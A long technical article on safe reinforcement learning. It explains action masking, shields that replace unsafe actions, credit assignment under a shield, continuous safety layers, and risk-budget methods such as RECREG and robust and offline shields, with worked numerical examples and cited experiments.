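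A policy-gradient method adjusts the logits to make an action more likely if a high return followed it. The size of each logit's adjustment depends on the derivative of log π(a) with respect to that logit, where a is the action taken. This derivative is 1 − π(a) for the logit of a and −π(b) for the logit of any other action b. If the masked agent takes the second action, the derivatives for the three logits are 0, 0.269 and −0.269. The first is zero because the program replaced that logit with a constant.

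A programmer can easily get this wrong by sampling from the masked probabilities but differentiating the original ones. The derivatives are then −0.665, 0.755 and −0.090. A positive return lowers the logit of the blocked action and a negative return raises it, although the agent has learned nothing about that action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) calls this naive masking and proves that differentiating the masked probabilities instead gives the true gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies.

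The agent also learns nothing about the actions a mask blocks. If a mask blocks *short* in Version A of the crossing, the probability of *long* is fixed at 1, so every derivative is zero. If the two logits start out equal, they will still be equal after a million episodes, and the agent will choose *short* half the time once the designer removes the mask.

### Masking in Q-learning

A masked Q-learning agent picks the highest entry among the permitted actions and explores at random among the same actions. The update needs a change too. As Krasowski and colleagues explain, the maximum over next actions should include only those that the shield permits in the next state:

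target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over permitted a′ only

Suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal, its table of action values starts at zero, and there is no discounting. One route takes five steps. The other starts with a step onto a ledge, where the shield blocks a shortcut and the permitted path takes eight more steps. The robot never takes the shortcut, so the shortcut's value stays at zero. If the update takes the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones, the value of stepping onto the ledge becomes −1 + 0 = −1, which looks better than the −5 of the other route. The robot therefore keeps choosing the ledge and loses 9 each time instead of 5.

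Q-learning normally corrects an overestimated action value when the agent tries the action, but a mask stops the agent from trying it. If the update takes the maximum over only the allowed actions, the ledge's value converges to −9 and the robot takes the five-step route.

### Masks compared with penalties

A designer can penalize an action instead of masking it, so the agent can still choose it. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources. The agent had to select a unit to command, but usually only two of the map's squares held one it could use, on maps of 16 to 576 squares. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, averaged four runs, and counted the task as solved at a return of 40.

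| Map | Mask | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 17.4 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, penalized agents learned to avoid invalid units completely but earned almost nothing. Naive masking earned about as much as correct masking, and more on the smallest map. But its policy changed much more with each update, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, while correct masking took 18%.

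An invalid command in μRTS only wastes a step, so these results are better evidence about exploration than about safety. A shield, by contrast, may block the most rewarding action available, such as *short*.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests masks on safety tasks in small grid worlds. In a task with slippery ground near lava, masked agents earned high rewards early in training and seldom slipped into the lava. The unmasked agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. In a second task, an adversary chased the agent, and the unmasked agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

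### Replacing the agent's choice

A shield can also act after the agent chooses an action. It lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one with either a random permitted action or a fixed failsafe action such as stopping. It needs no access to the agent's internals, so it also works for an agent someone else has already trained. It can also take less computation than a mask, because a program with a failsafe ready only has to check the proposed action instead of every action. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares using a shield during training (a pre-shield) with adding one to an agent trained without it (a post-shield).

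The choice of method affects how often the agent executes each safe action. With the same logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| | First action (unsafe) | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Random replacement | 0 | 0.577 | 0.423 |
| Third action as failsafe | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 |

Replacing a blocked action with a random one adds exploration. A fixed failsafe can dominate the agent's behaviour, as in the last row, where the agent mostly executes the action it ranks lowest.

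### Which action gets the credit

When the shield overrides a choice, the program can credit the result to the action the agent proposed, with or without subtracting a penalty, or to the action the environment executed. Suppose a shield replaces *short* with *long* in Version A, and a Q-learning agent continues to explore.

| What the update records | Final value of *short* | Final value of *long* | Greedy choice without the shield |
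|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 4 | 4 | depends on the tie-break |
| Executed action | its starting value | 4 | depends on the starting value |
| Proposed action, penalty of 1 | 3 | 4 | long |

**Crediting the proposed action** treats the shield as part of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues write this as a modified MDP in which each unsafe action has the transition probabilities and expected reward of its replacement. If the shield never changes, this is an ordinary MDP, so the usual convergence results apply. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way converges to the best safe policy if the shield prevents all violations and restricts the agent as little as possible.

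Policy-gradient methods need no correction here, because the proposed action came from the policy. *FAITH* (2026) uses PPO this way, with no safety term in the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also trains robot controllers inside a filtered environment without penalizing overrides. Both use continuous actions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends crediting the executed action instead, because otherwise the value function would assign outcomes to actions that never took place. This is a good reason if the values are meant to describe the environment without the shield. But if the shield stays on permanently, 4 is the correct value for proposing *short*.

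**Crediting the executed action** suits Q-learning because Q-learning is off-policy. The values of the safe actions are accurate, but the value of an unsafe action never changes. If *short* starts at 10, the agent will propose it in every episode, and the shield will replace it with *long* each time. If this happened in a state with several safe actions, the replacement rule would choose among them, and the learned values would have no effect. The program can avoid this by masking unsafe actions when it picks the greedy action and when it computes the maximum in the update.

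Crediting the executed action distorts policy-gradient updates. In the failsafe row of the earlier table, the agent executes the third action with probability 0.755, but its policy gives that action a probability of only 0.090. The update therefore gives the action about 8.4 times too much weight. An off-policy correction multiplies each update by the policy's probability divided by the execution probability, which is 0.119 for the third action.

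This corrects the weight of the safe actions but still leaves out the cases where the agent proposes an unsafe one. With raw returns, the corrected update has the same effect as giving the unsafe action a return of zero. In Version A, the agent would learn to prefer *long*, because 4 is more than 0. If all returns were negative, it would learn to propose unsafe actions.

**Adding a penalty** for each override gives the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. With exact values, the penalty does not reduce the best achievable reward under the shield, because the agent can always avoid it by proposing the replacement action itself. A penalty for actual harm has to be the right size, as the crossing example showed, but any positive override penalty breaks the tie between *short* and *long*. In practice, a large override penalty can still discourage exploration, as in μRTS.

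### What happens when the shield is removed

An agent trained with a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in their *Snake* game by removing the shield after training. Agents trained without a shield clearly outperformed those trained with one and violated the safety rule less often. Shielded agents that received no feedback about unsafe actions had failed to learn the safety constraints. In a variant with feedback, the program also updated the value of each blocked action with a reward of −100, which improved learning while the shield was on.

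Huang and Ontañón's agents retained more of their skill when the mask was removed, but they selected an invalid unit 64 to 165 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. In a dangerous environment, a single mistake of this kind might destroy the agent.

Carr and colleagues compared removing the shield suddenly with phasing it out gradually, because they expected an agent to rely too much on a shield that disappears all at once. In the gradual version, the shield acts with a probability that decreases over time, so the agent sometimes executes an unsafe action and receives the negative reward.

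Fading out a shield only works if harm reduces the agent's reward. In Version A, a fall doesn't reduce it. With a shield that acts 90% of the time, proposing *short* is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, compared with 4 for *long*. The agent would learn to propose *short* while the shield was fading and keep choosing it once the shield was gone. Gradual removal also exposes the agent to the danger, so Carr and colleagues suggest it for overly conservative shields, where entering some of the forbidden states is unfortunate but not critical.

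A designer who needs a safety guarantee cannot rely on penalties alone and has to keep the shield on after training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, unshielded agents received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation during training. Higher penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety.

### Safety layers for continuous actions

If actions are numbers, a shield can correct an unsafe choice by a small amount. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this with a safety layer, a final stage of the policy that moves each action to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. They consider physical quantities such as a temperature that must stay below a limit C. The layer predicts the next value of the quantity with a linear model:

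next value ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current value, a is the action, which may have several components, and g(s) is a list of coefficients from a neural network. Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers train this network on single steps from 1,000 episodes of random actions. These actions can violate the constraint, and a violation ends the episode early.

The layer then looks for the action with the smallest squared distance from the proposed action u that keeps the predicted value at or below C. Because the model is linear in the action, the answer has a simple formula:

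- λ = max( 0, (g · u + c − C) / (g · g) )
- corrected action = u − λg

Suppose the current value is 3, the limit is 5, the coefficient is 2 and the policy proposes an action of 1.5. The predicted value is 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6, so λ = 1/4 and the corrected action is 1.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The new prediction is 5, which equals the limit.

The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correction at a time. The model also predicts only one step ahead, which Dalal and colleagues justify by focusing on systems where a correction in one or a few steps is enough. In their simulations, the layer prevented all violations during training and sped up learning.

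### Why the correction fails for unordered actions

For discrete actions, Dalal and colleagues suggest an easier method: training a classifier on existing data and removing the actions it predicts will violate a constraint. Their correction formula would not work because it depends on the order and spacing of the numbers assigned to the actions. Suppose a program stores left, wait and right as 0, 1 and 2, and both left and right lead to a collision. If a collision scores 1 and no collision scores 0, the three scores are 1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line through these points is flat, so the model predicts the same score for all three actions and cannot identify the safe one. Even with a better fit, the formula could return 0.7, which does not correspond to any action.

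The program could instead represent the actions as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A linear model can then fit any costs exactly, because each action has its own coefficient. But every pair of actions is the same distance apart, so if one action is unsafe and the other two are safe, the two safe actions are tied as the nearest replacement.

Points between these three, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), are probability distributions over the actions, so a safety layer for unordered actions can adjust the distribution instead of the action. The expected cost of a distribution, Σ π(a) c(a), is exactly linear in the probabilities.

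### Moving the probabilities

The layer can measure the change from the original distribution π to a new one π′ by the KL divergence, as CPO does: KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(a) log( π′(a) / π(a) ). If π′ must avoid all unsafe actions, masking gives the smallest possible divergence. Let Z be the total probability that π gives to safe actions, and let π_mask be the masked distribution, which is π(a)/Z for each safe action. Substituting π(a) = Z π_mask(a) into the definition gives:

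KL(π′ ‖ π) = KL(π′ ‖ π_mask) + log(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every π′ that avoids unsafe actions, and the first is zero only if π′ is the masked distribution. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, masking the first action gives a divergence of 1.09, compared with 1.15 for replacing it with a uniformly random safe action.

The same approach also works for a limit on expected cost. The program now minimises the divergence subject to Σ π′(a) c(a) ≤ d. Adding the constraint with a multiplier λ and setting the derivative for each probability to zero gives log(π′(a)/π(a)) = −λc(a) + constant, and therefore:

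π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ c(a))

In a softmax policy, this subtracts λc(a) from each logit. If the original distribution already meets the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise the program raises λ until the expected cost equals d. It can find this value by bisection, because the expected cost falls as λ rises.

Suppose the agent in Version A goes short with probability 0.8, so the odds of *short* against *long* are 4 to 1. The threshold of 0.05 requires even odds, so the layer lowers the probability of *short* to 0.5. Because *short* leads to 0.1 expected falls, λ must satisfy 4 · exp(−0.1λ) = 1, which gives λ = 10 log 4, or about 13.9. This λ depends only on how far the policy's probabilities have to move, whereas the break-even value of 60 in the linear program depends on the rewards.

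Masking unsafe actions is the limiting case of penalizing them with a Lagrange multiplier λ. If the constraint cost is 1 for unsafe actions and 0 for safe ones, and the cost limit is zero, λ has to grow without bound. Subtracting 10^8 from the logits of unsafe actions closely approximates this case.

Like a shield, the layer can hide what the policy has learned. If the program treats λ as a constant when it computes the gradient, the higher reward for *short* keeps raising its logit, and the layer increases λ to compensate. The agent still goes short half the time, but it would go short almost every time if the designer removed the layer. If the program also differentiates through λ, the gradient is zero, because small changes in the logits leave the layer's output at 0.5.

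In tasks with several steps, the safety layer does not by itself account for future harm or divide the allowed risk among the steps. The designer has to include both immediate and future harm in c(a) and decide how much risk to allow at each step.

### How replacement and masking perform

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection to the nearest safe action, and masking on two simulated control tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten runs each. DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and one version of PPO chose among discrete actions, while TD3, SAC and another version of PPO used continuous ones. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

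All three methods prevented every violation. On the quadrotor task, random replacement had the highest average reward across the five algorithms when updates assigned the reward to the proposed action. Adding a penalty for overrides raised the average reward further, above that of the unshielded agents.

That average is easy to beat because the three unshielded agents with continuous actions failed the task, with final rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 (closer to zero is better). The unshielded PPO agent with discrete actions scored −0.11 and committed no violations in the final test. The results for shielded versions of that agent are more relevant to small discrete agents.

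| Discrete PPO on the quadrotor | Reward | Steps with an override |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, proposed action | −0.13 | 2% |
| Random replacement, proposed action with penalty | −0.11 | 0% |
| Random replacement, executed action | −0.42 | 82% |
| Random replacement, both records | −0.38 | 32% |
| Masking | −0.25 | not comparable |

"Both records" means that the program stored each override twice, once with the executed action and once with the proposed action and a penalty. Crediting the executed action was by far the worst choice, as expected, because the method assumes its data come from its own policy.

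DQN, which is off-policy, earned rewards between −0.05 and −0.07 with random replacement under all four ways of recording an override. With masking, it earned −0.15. These results support Krasowski and colleagues' general advice to use a penalty where possible and to credit the executed action only in off-policy methods.

The advantage of replacement over masking is less certain for discrete actions. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for masked PPO on the quadrotor and 0.16 for masked DQN. On the pendulum, masked PPO did slightly better than PPO with random replacement, at −0.07 against −0.09 to −0.13. Krasowski and colleagues say discrete masking is easy to implement and performs well.

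### Choosing a better replacement

Neither a random replacement nor a fixed failsafe takes account of which safe action would help the agent reach its goal. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement by its expected return. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and uses it to practise on simulated steps. Their shield works only after training, when the environment may have changed:

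1. Check whether the agent's greedy policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does, follow it.
2. Otherwise, make a temporary copy of the Q-values for the states within N + 1 steps.
3. Simulate actions from states within N steps, replace any unsafe ones with safe ones, and update the copy with the results.
4. Choose an action from the updated copy, with a small chance of a random choice. Check the action once more and execute a safe one.

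The simulated updates are applied to the proposed action, so the copied Q-values describe the environment with the shield in place. The final check guarantees safety even if these values are wrong. The original Q-values stay unchanged, so the agent can return to its old route when an obstacle disappears. The copied Q-values converge to the best safe values if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state and the environment doesn't change.

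Jin and colleagues tested the shield on two grids of at most 7 × 7 squares. In the first, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The agent could move in four directions or stop. The table gives the number of steps relative to the shortest safe path, averaged over several starting squares, and the computing time per step.

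| Method | Path, obstacles | Seconds per step | Path, gate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained on the new grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with stopping | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

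Without a shield, the original agent collided with the new obstacles and the closed gate. The simple shield left it permanently stuck in front of the obstacles. With N = 0, the predictive shield revised only the current state's values. The neighbouring states' values were still based on the blocked route being open, so the agent went round in a loop. With one more step of lookahead, the agent found a way past.

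The simple shield did best at the gate because waiting happened to be optimal there. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, the detour would have been better.

These experiments are small, and stopping is an especially poor replacement when an obstacle never moves. Jin and colleagues did not compare their method with random safe replacements, which might also have got the agent past the obstacles eventually. Moving obstacles would be harder because the shield must allow for everywhere they could reach. An obstacle that moves one square per step could be in any of 25 squares by the third prediction step, according to the researchers, which is more than half of either grid.

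## Building a shield from data

Most of the shields described so far need a model of the environment supplied in advance. An agent that has to build its own shield from experience can learn that an action is dangerous only by trying it, which is what the shield is supposed to prevent. If an agent in Version A of the crossing knows nothing about *short* and tries it in ten episodes, it falls at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

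Any method for learning a shield therefore has to assume something in advance or accept some harm while it learns, and that choice determines when its guarantee starts. An agent may be safe from its first step, safe once it has collected enough data, or safe only in the limit, meaning that its risk settles within the threshold as its experience grows without bound. A guarantee in the limit does not cover any particular episode. The zero-violation learners for constrained MDPs are safe from the first step because the designer gives them a safe policy to start with.

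### Exploring outwards from safe ground

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an agent should explore only where it expects to be able to come back. Their agent holds a belief about the transition probabilities. A policy is safe if, under that belief, the agent has at least a chosen probability of being able to return to its starting state after following the policy. For example, a rover may drive into a shallow valley but not into a crater with steep walls.

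The rule excludes any fall that ends the episode, because the agent cannot return from it. It still allows harm that the agent can drive away from, such as hitting a pedestrian. The agent is safe from the first step only if its initial belief is accurate enough to tell valleys from craters.

In 2016, Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause instead assumed that every action has a single outcome, which the agent knows. The agent doesn't know each state's safety value, which must stay above a limit. It starts in a seed set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and the safety value changes smoothly from one state to the next.

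Suppose the agent may only enter squares with a value of at least 0, the starting square has a value of 5, and neighbouring squares differ by at most 2. Squares one and two steps away have values of at least 3 and 1, so the agent can enter them. A square three steps away could have a value of −1, so the agent can't enter it yet. If the agent walks two steps out and measures a 4 there, the next two squares in that direction must be at least 2 and 0, so the safe region grows. The actual method replaces the fixed limit of 2 with a statistical model of how values vary, and it also requires a safe path back.

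This keeps the agent safe from the first step with high probability. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about the slope of a hillside, but it doesn't help with the crossing, because the agent can't infer how dangerous *short* is from what it learns from *long*. The safe region therefore never grows.

### RECREG: a task policy with a backup

In Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG, the agent keeps two tables of Q-values, one for a task policy that pursues reward and one for a backup policy that only minimises the probability of harm. The method requires neither a seed set nor smoothness.

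The backup table needs costs that don't depend on when harm occurs. A bad state costs 1 per step, and the agent can't leave it. Discounting applies only to the steps spent there, so every episode with harm costs exactly 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, harm costs 10, so an entry of 0.5 means a 5% risk.

The designer also chooses a risk budget ε_t for each time step t, and these budgets must add up to no more than the threshold. At every step the agent does the following:

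1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The shield estimates the probability of harm if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on.
3. If the estimate is below ε_t, the agent executes the proposal.
4. Otherwise, the program moves the task value of the proposed action towards zero, and the agent executes the backup policy's action.
5. The program updates both tables with the result of the executed action.

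For episodes of T steps, the designer can set every ε_t to the threshold divided by T. For tasks that never end, the budgets have to shrink, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest setting ε_t to 6/π² times the threshold, divided by (t + 1)². The first step then receives 61% of the threshold and the tenth step 0.6%.

Their first theorem guarantees that if the risk check is correct and the backup policy meets the threshold from every starting state, the shielded agent stays within the threshold however badly the task policy behaves. The proof starts from the last step on which the shield let the task policy act. The agent follows the backup policy from then on, so the remaining risk is below that step's budget. The proof then adds the budgets of the earlier steps.

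This leaves out the backup policy's own risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.06 and the agent must first take an unavoidable step with a risk of 0.05. It then chooses between a harmless action and one with a risk of 0.025. Splitting the threshold evenly gives each step a budget of 0.03. No action fits the first budget, so the backup policy takes the unavoidable step. The shield then permits the risky action, because its risk is below the second budget. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025, or about 0.074, which exceeds the threshold even though all the theorem's conditions hold. A designer can fix this by subtracting the backup policy's risk from the threshold and dividing only the remainder, here 0.01, between the steps. When the backup policy has no risk, as in the crossing, the theorem holds as stated.

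### The price of fixed budgets

Version B of the crossing has a threshold of 0.10 and two steps, so an even split gives each step a risk budget of 0.05. *Short* has a risk of 0.1, so the shield blocks it at both crossings. The agent earns 8, while the best policy within the threshold earns 14. If the shield permits a risk exactly equal to the budget, giving the whole threshold to the second step would solve this, but the designer would have to know in advance when the risk is worth taking.

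Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a less wasteful variant that carries the remaining risk budget forward. After each step, it subtracts only that step's immediate risk and rescales what is left to account for the agent having survived. In Version B, an agent that goes long first still has a budget of 0.10 for the second crossing, so it can earn 14.

The theorem doesn't cover this version, because the amounts available at each step can now add up to more than the threshold. The agent's total risk can therefore exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.11 and a hallway leads with equal probability to a left room with an unavoidable risk of 0.2 or a right room with an optional risk of 0.1. Walking down the hallway has no immediate risk, so the agent arrives in either room with 0.11 left. The shield then permits the optional risk on the right, which brings the total to 0.5 × 0.2 +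 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The shield that makes the agent assign a separate budget to every next state avoids this error but needs a much larger set of actions.

### Why rejected actions get a value of zero

Some mistakes a shield makes while learning affect the task table even after the shield corrects them. Suppose the shield in Version A lets *short* through at first, so its value climbs to 10, and then learns to block it. If only executed actions were credited, the value would stay at 10. With RECREG's update and a learning rate of 0.1, it drops by 10% at each rejection and falls below *long*'s value of 4 after nine rejections.

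Zero works as a penalty only if no reward is negative, because otherwise the agent could learn to prefer the rejected actions. Adding a large enough constant to every reward removes the negative values, but it can change which policy is best when episodes differ in length, because the agent collects the constant more times in longer episodes.

Under this update, the task values converge to the best values available within the per-step budgets. In Version B with an even split, the best value is 8.

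### Three ways to check the risk

RECREG's exact mode computes the risk of every action in advance from known transition probabilities, so the agent is safe from its first step.

The other two modes calculate risk only over a horizon of H steps. They assume that any action whose long-run risk reaches its budget already reaches it within H steps. For instance, a car that is too close to the wall to stop soon hits it. Slow dangers can also satisfy the assumption, because a risk of 0.001 per step exceeds a budget of 0.05 after 52 steps.

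In a finite MDP with a fixed backup policy, such a horizon exists unless a risk exactly equals its budget, but its length is harder to determine. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest using prior knowledge or raising H until the agent is as safe as required. The second approach requires observing the agent's failures while H is too small.

In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its own counts. If each estimated distribution is within α of the true one, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, forecasts t steps ahead are off by at most αt. To estimate the risk over H steps to within ε′, the agent needs every distribution to be within ε′/H of the true one. It then permits an action only if the estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε′.

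The number of visits that each state-action pair needs for this accuracy is of order

(H/ε′)² · S · log(A S/δ)

for S states, A actions and a failure probability of δ. With a horizon of 10, an error of 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million visits per pair before constants. The explicit formula in the proof gives about 157 million. A robot that acted once per second would need more than 11,000 years to make 900 million visits to all 400 pairs.

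The theorem also allows a failure probability of 2δ at each step, and these add up. At δ = 0.05, the bound on the total failure probability reaches 1 after ten steps, so it no longer guarantees anything. Reducing that total to 0.05 over ten steps requires δ = 0.0025, which raises the count to about 1.2 billion.

The agent has to visit the dangerous state-action pairs as often as the harmless ones. Version A has only three states (before the gap, across it and fallen) and a horizon of one step, but the formula still requires about 144,000 tries of *short* for an error of 0.01, and about 14,000 of those would end in a fall. An agent may well be safe long before then, but the guarantee holds only once it has enough data.

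When the learned model is larger, the program can estimate risk by simulating paths through it. Each check of a proposed action takes about 74,000 simulated paths at the same error and failure probability.

Instead of transition counts, the model-free mode stores a table of risks for each number of remaining steps, and learns each table from the one with one step fewer. For 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, the tables have 4,000 entries in total. The shield allows an action if its entry for the full horizon is at most ε_t, but this mode is safe only in the limit.

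### The agent cannot both obey the shield and keep learning

The convergence theorem for the two learning modes requires the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the shield makes this harder by rejecting some actions. The agent can update the task table for a rejected action without executing it, because the update uses zero. To update the backup table and the risk estimates, it has to execute the action and observe the outcome.

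Suppose the budget in Version A is 0.15, so that *short* is acceptable, and the agent estimates the risk of *short* as the share of tries that ended in a fall. One agent in ten falls on its first try, estimates the risk at 1, blocks *short* and never corrects the estimate. To meet the theorem's condition, the agent would have to execute blocked actions occasionally, giving up some of the protection it has learned.

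The opposite error, treating an unsafe action as safe, is more dangerous. In the convergence proof, the backup table starts at zero, so every action looks safe until the agent has experienced harm.

### What a safety critic should predict

Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, also pairs a task policy with a recovery policy. It blocks an action when the risk predicted by a learned function, called a safety critic, exceeds a limit. RECREG's estimate assumes that the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. Goodall and Belardinelli describe Recovery RL's critic as instead predicting the risk of continuing with the combined policy, in which the task policy acts whenever the shield allows it. They argue that this makes the shield too conservative, because a safe continuation may exist even if the agent wouldn't choose it.

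The crossing shows both the strength and the weakness of this critic. If the critic is accurate and its limit is 0.10, *short* has a risk of 0.10 at the second crossing of Version B, and the shield allows it. At the first crossing, the critic's estimate includes the risk of that later choice, so *short* has a risk of 0.19 and the shield blocks it. The agent goes long and then short and earns 14, which is the optimum, compared with 8 for RECREG with an even split.

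If *short* earned 12 at the first crossing, the best policy would be *short* then *long*, for a reward of 15.6. Recovery RL's critic would still block the first *short*, because the task policy would still propose *short* at the second crossing, and the agent's reward would stay at 14. RECREG could reach 15.6 if the designer assigned the whole threshold to the first step.

The shield uses the critic to decide which actions to permit, and the critic's predictions depend on which actions the shield will permit later. Recovery RL has no proof that the two converge to a safe combination. RECREG avoids this circularity because its backup policy can learn independently of the task.

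### Putting the uncertainty into the shield

A learned model is dangerous mainly when a program treats its estimates as exact. If an agent in Version A has tried *short* ten times, there is a 35% chance that it has not fallen. In that case, it would estimate the risk at zero, always go short and exceed the threshold by a factor of two.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep an interval for every transition probability and build the shield for the worst case within those intervals. Their method has three stages:

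1. Sample every state-action pair many times in a simulator and compute an interval for each transition probability.
2. Compute the minimal risk of each state on the assumption that an opponent picks the most harmful probabilities the intervals allow.
3. Train the agent under a shield based on those worst-case risks.

The first stage produces a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single one. The shield works like the one that lets an agent divide its risk budget among the next states, except that the average of the new budgets must not exceed the old budget, whichever probabilities the opponent chooses from the set.

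In Version A, the worst case is the upper end of the interval for the fall probability. The agent can choose *short* with a probability of 0.05 divided by that upper end. The table assumes that one try in ten ended in a fall and that the agent knows *long* is harmless.

| Tries of *short* in the simulator | 95% interval for its risk | How often the agent may go short | Expected reward | True risk |
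|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 11% | 4.7 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 28% | 5.7 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 42% | 6.5 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 47% | 6.8 | 0.047 |

A shortage of data therefore reduces the agent's reward but not its safety. RECREG's model-based guarantee applies only above a fixed level of accuracy, while a robust shield is valid at any sample size for which one exists. If the intervals are so wide that even the most cautious policy exceeds the threshold in the worst case, no shield exists and the designer has to collect more samples.

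All the intervals contain the true probabilities simultaneously with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. When they do, every policy the shield permits meets the threshold in the real environment, from the first training step onwards. Any harm involved in estimating the probabilities occurs in the simulator. If the simulator models the real environment incorrectly, the confidence level does not apply there.

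Counting alone can never show that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 tries of *long* without a fall, the 95% interval for its risk still extends to 0.0037, so the risk over twenty such steps could be about 7%. The designer must therefore also supply either the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action, or a lower limit on the probability of any transition that exists. If every real transition has a probability of at least 0.05, 72 tries of *long* without a fall are enough to rule one out at the same confidence.

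Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is no stricter than the intervals require. If the worst-case risks are exact, the shield allows a policy as good as any that is safe for every model in the set. If they are only upper bounds, the theorem limits the loss in return. For example, the loss is at most about 0.49 when the bounds are within 0.001 of the exact values, the threshold exceeds the initial worst-case risk by 0.04, and returns lie between −10 and 10. With more samples, the intervals shrink and the policies approach the best safe policy for the real environment.

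In the experiments, the researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, and as the number of samples increased, their rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. On a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples were not enough to build a robust shield. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

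The failures of the second shield are more informative than the successes of the first. The researchers estimated safety from 15 evaluation episodes and averaged over three runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation, so the case for the robust shield rests mostly on the proof.

### Shielding with a fixed dataset

Sometimes the designer has only a record of what an earlier policy did, and no simulator. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from such a record in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The agent takes no actions while it learns, so the only danger comes from the policy it ends up with.

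The designer must know which states are bad, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The program estimates the transition probabilities from the data and puts an interval around each one. For each action, it then computes the worst-case probability of reaching a target without passing through a bad state. The shield allows the action if that probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the safety threshold.

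The shield applies this test separately in each state, without counting the risk the agent has already taken. Like Jansen and colleagues' shield, it therefore doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. Galesloot and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the computation manageable.

The intervals are wide when data are scarce. Each has a half-width of √( log(2/δ_T)/(2N) ), where N is the number of records for the state-action pair and δ_T is the error probability assigned to one transition. In a world with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states per action, an overall confidence of 90% gives a half-width of 0.22 at 100 records. An action that might lead to a bad state but never did in those 100 records would still have a worst-case risk of about 0.22 and fail a threshold of 0.2. Reducing the half-width to 0.05 takes about 2,000 records.

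If no action in a state passes, the program permits the one that comes closest to passing and any others nearly as good. The agent can still act, but the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

The shield has to work with the learning method, in this case safe policy improvement. "Safe" here means only that the new policy is unlikely to do much worse than the baseline policy that collected the data, which may itself be harmful. In each state, the main algorithm, SPIBB, keeps the baseline's probability for every action with too few records and gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

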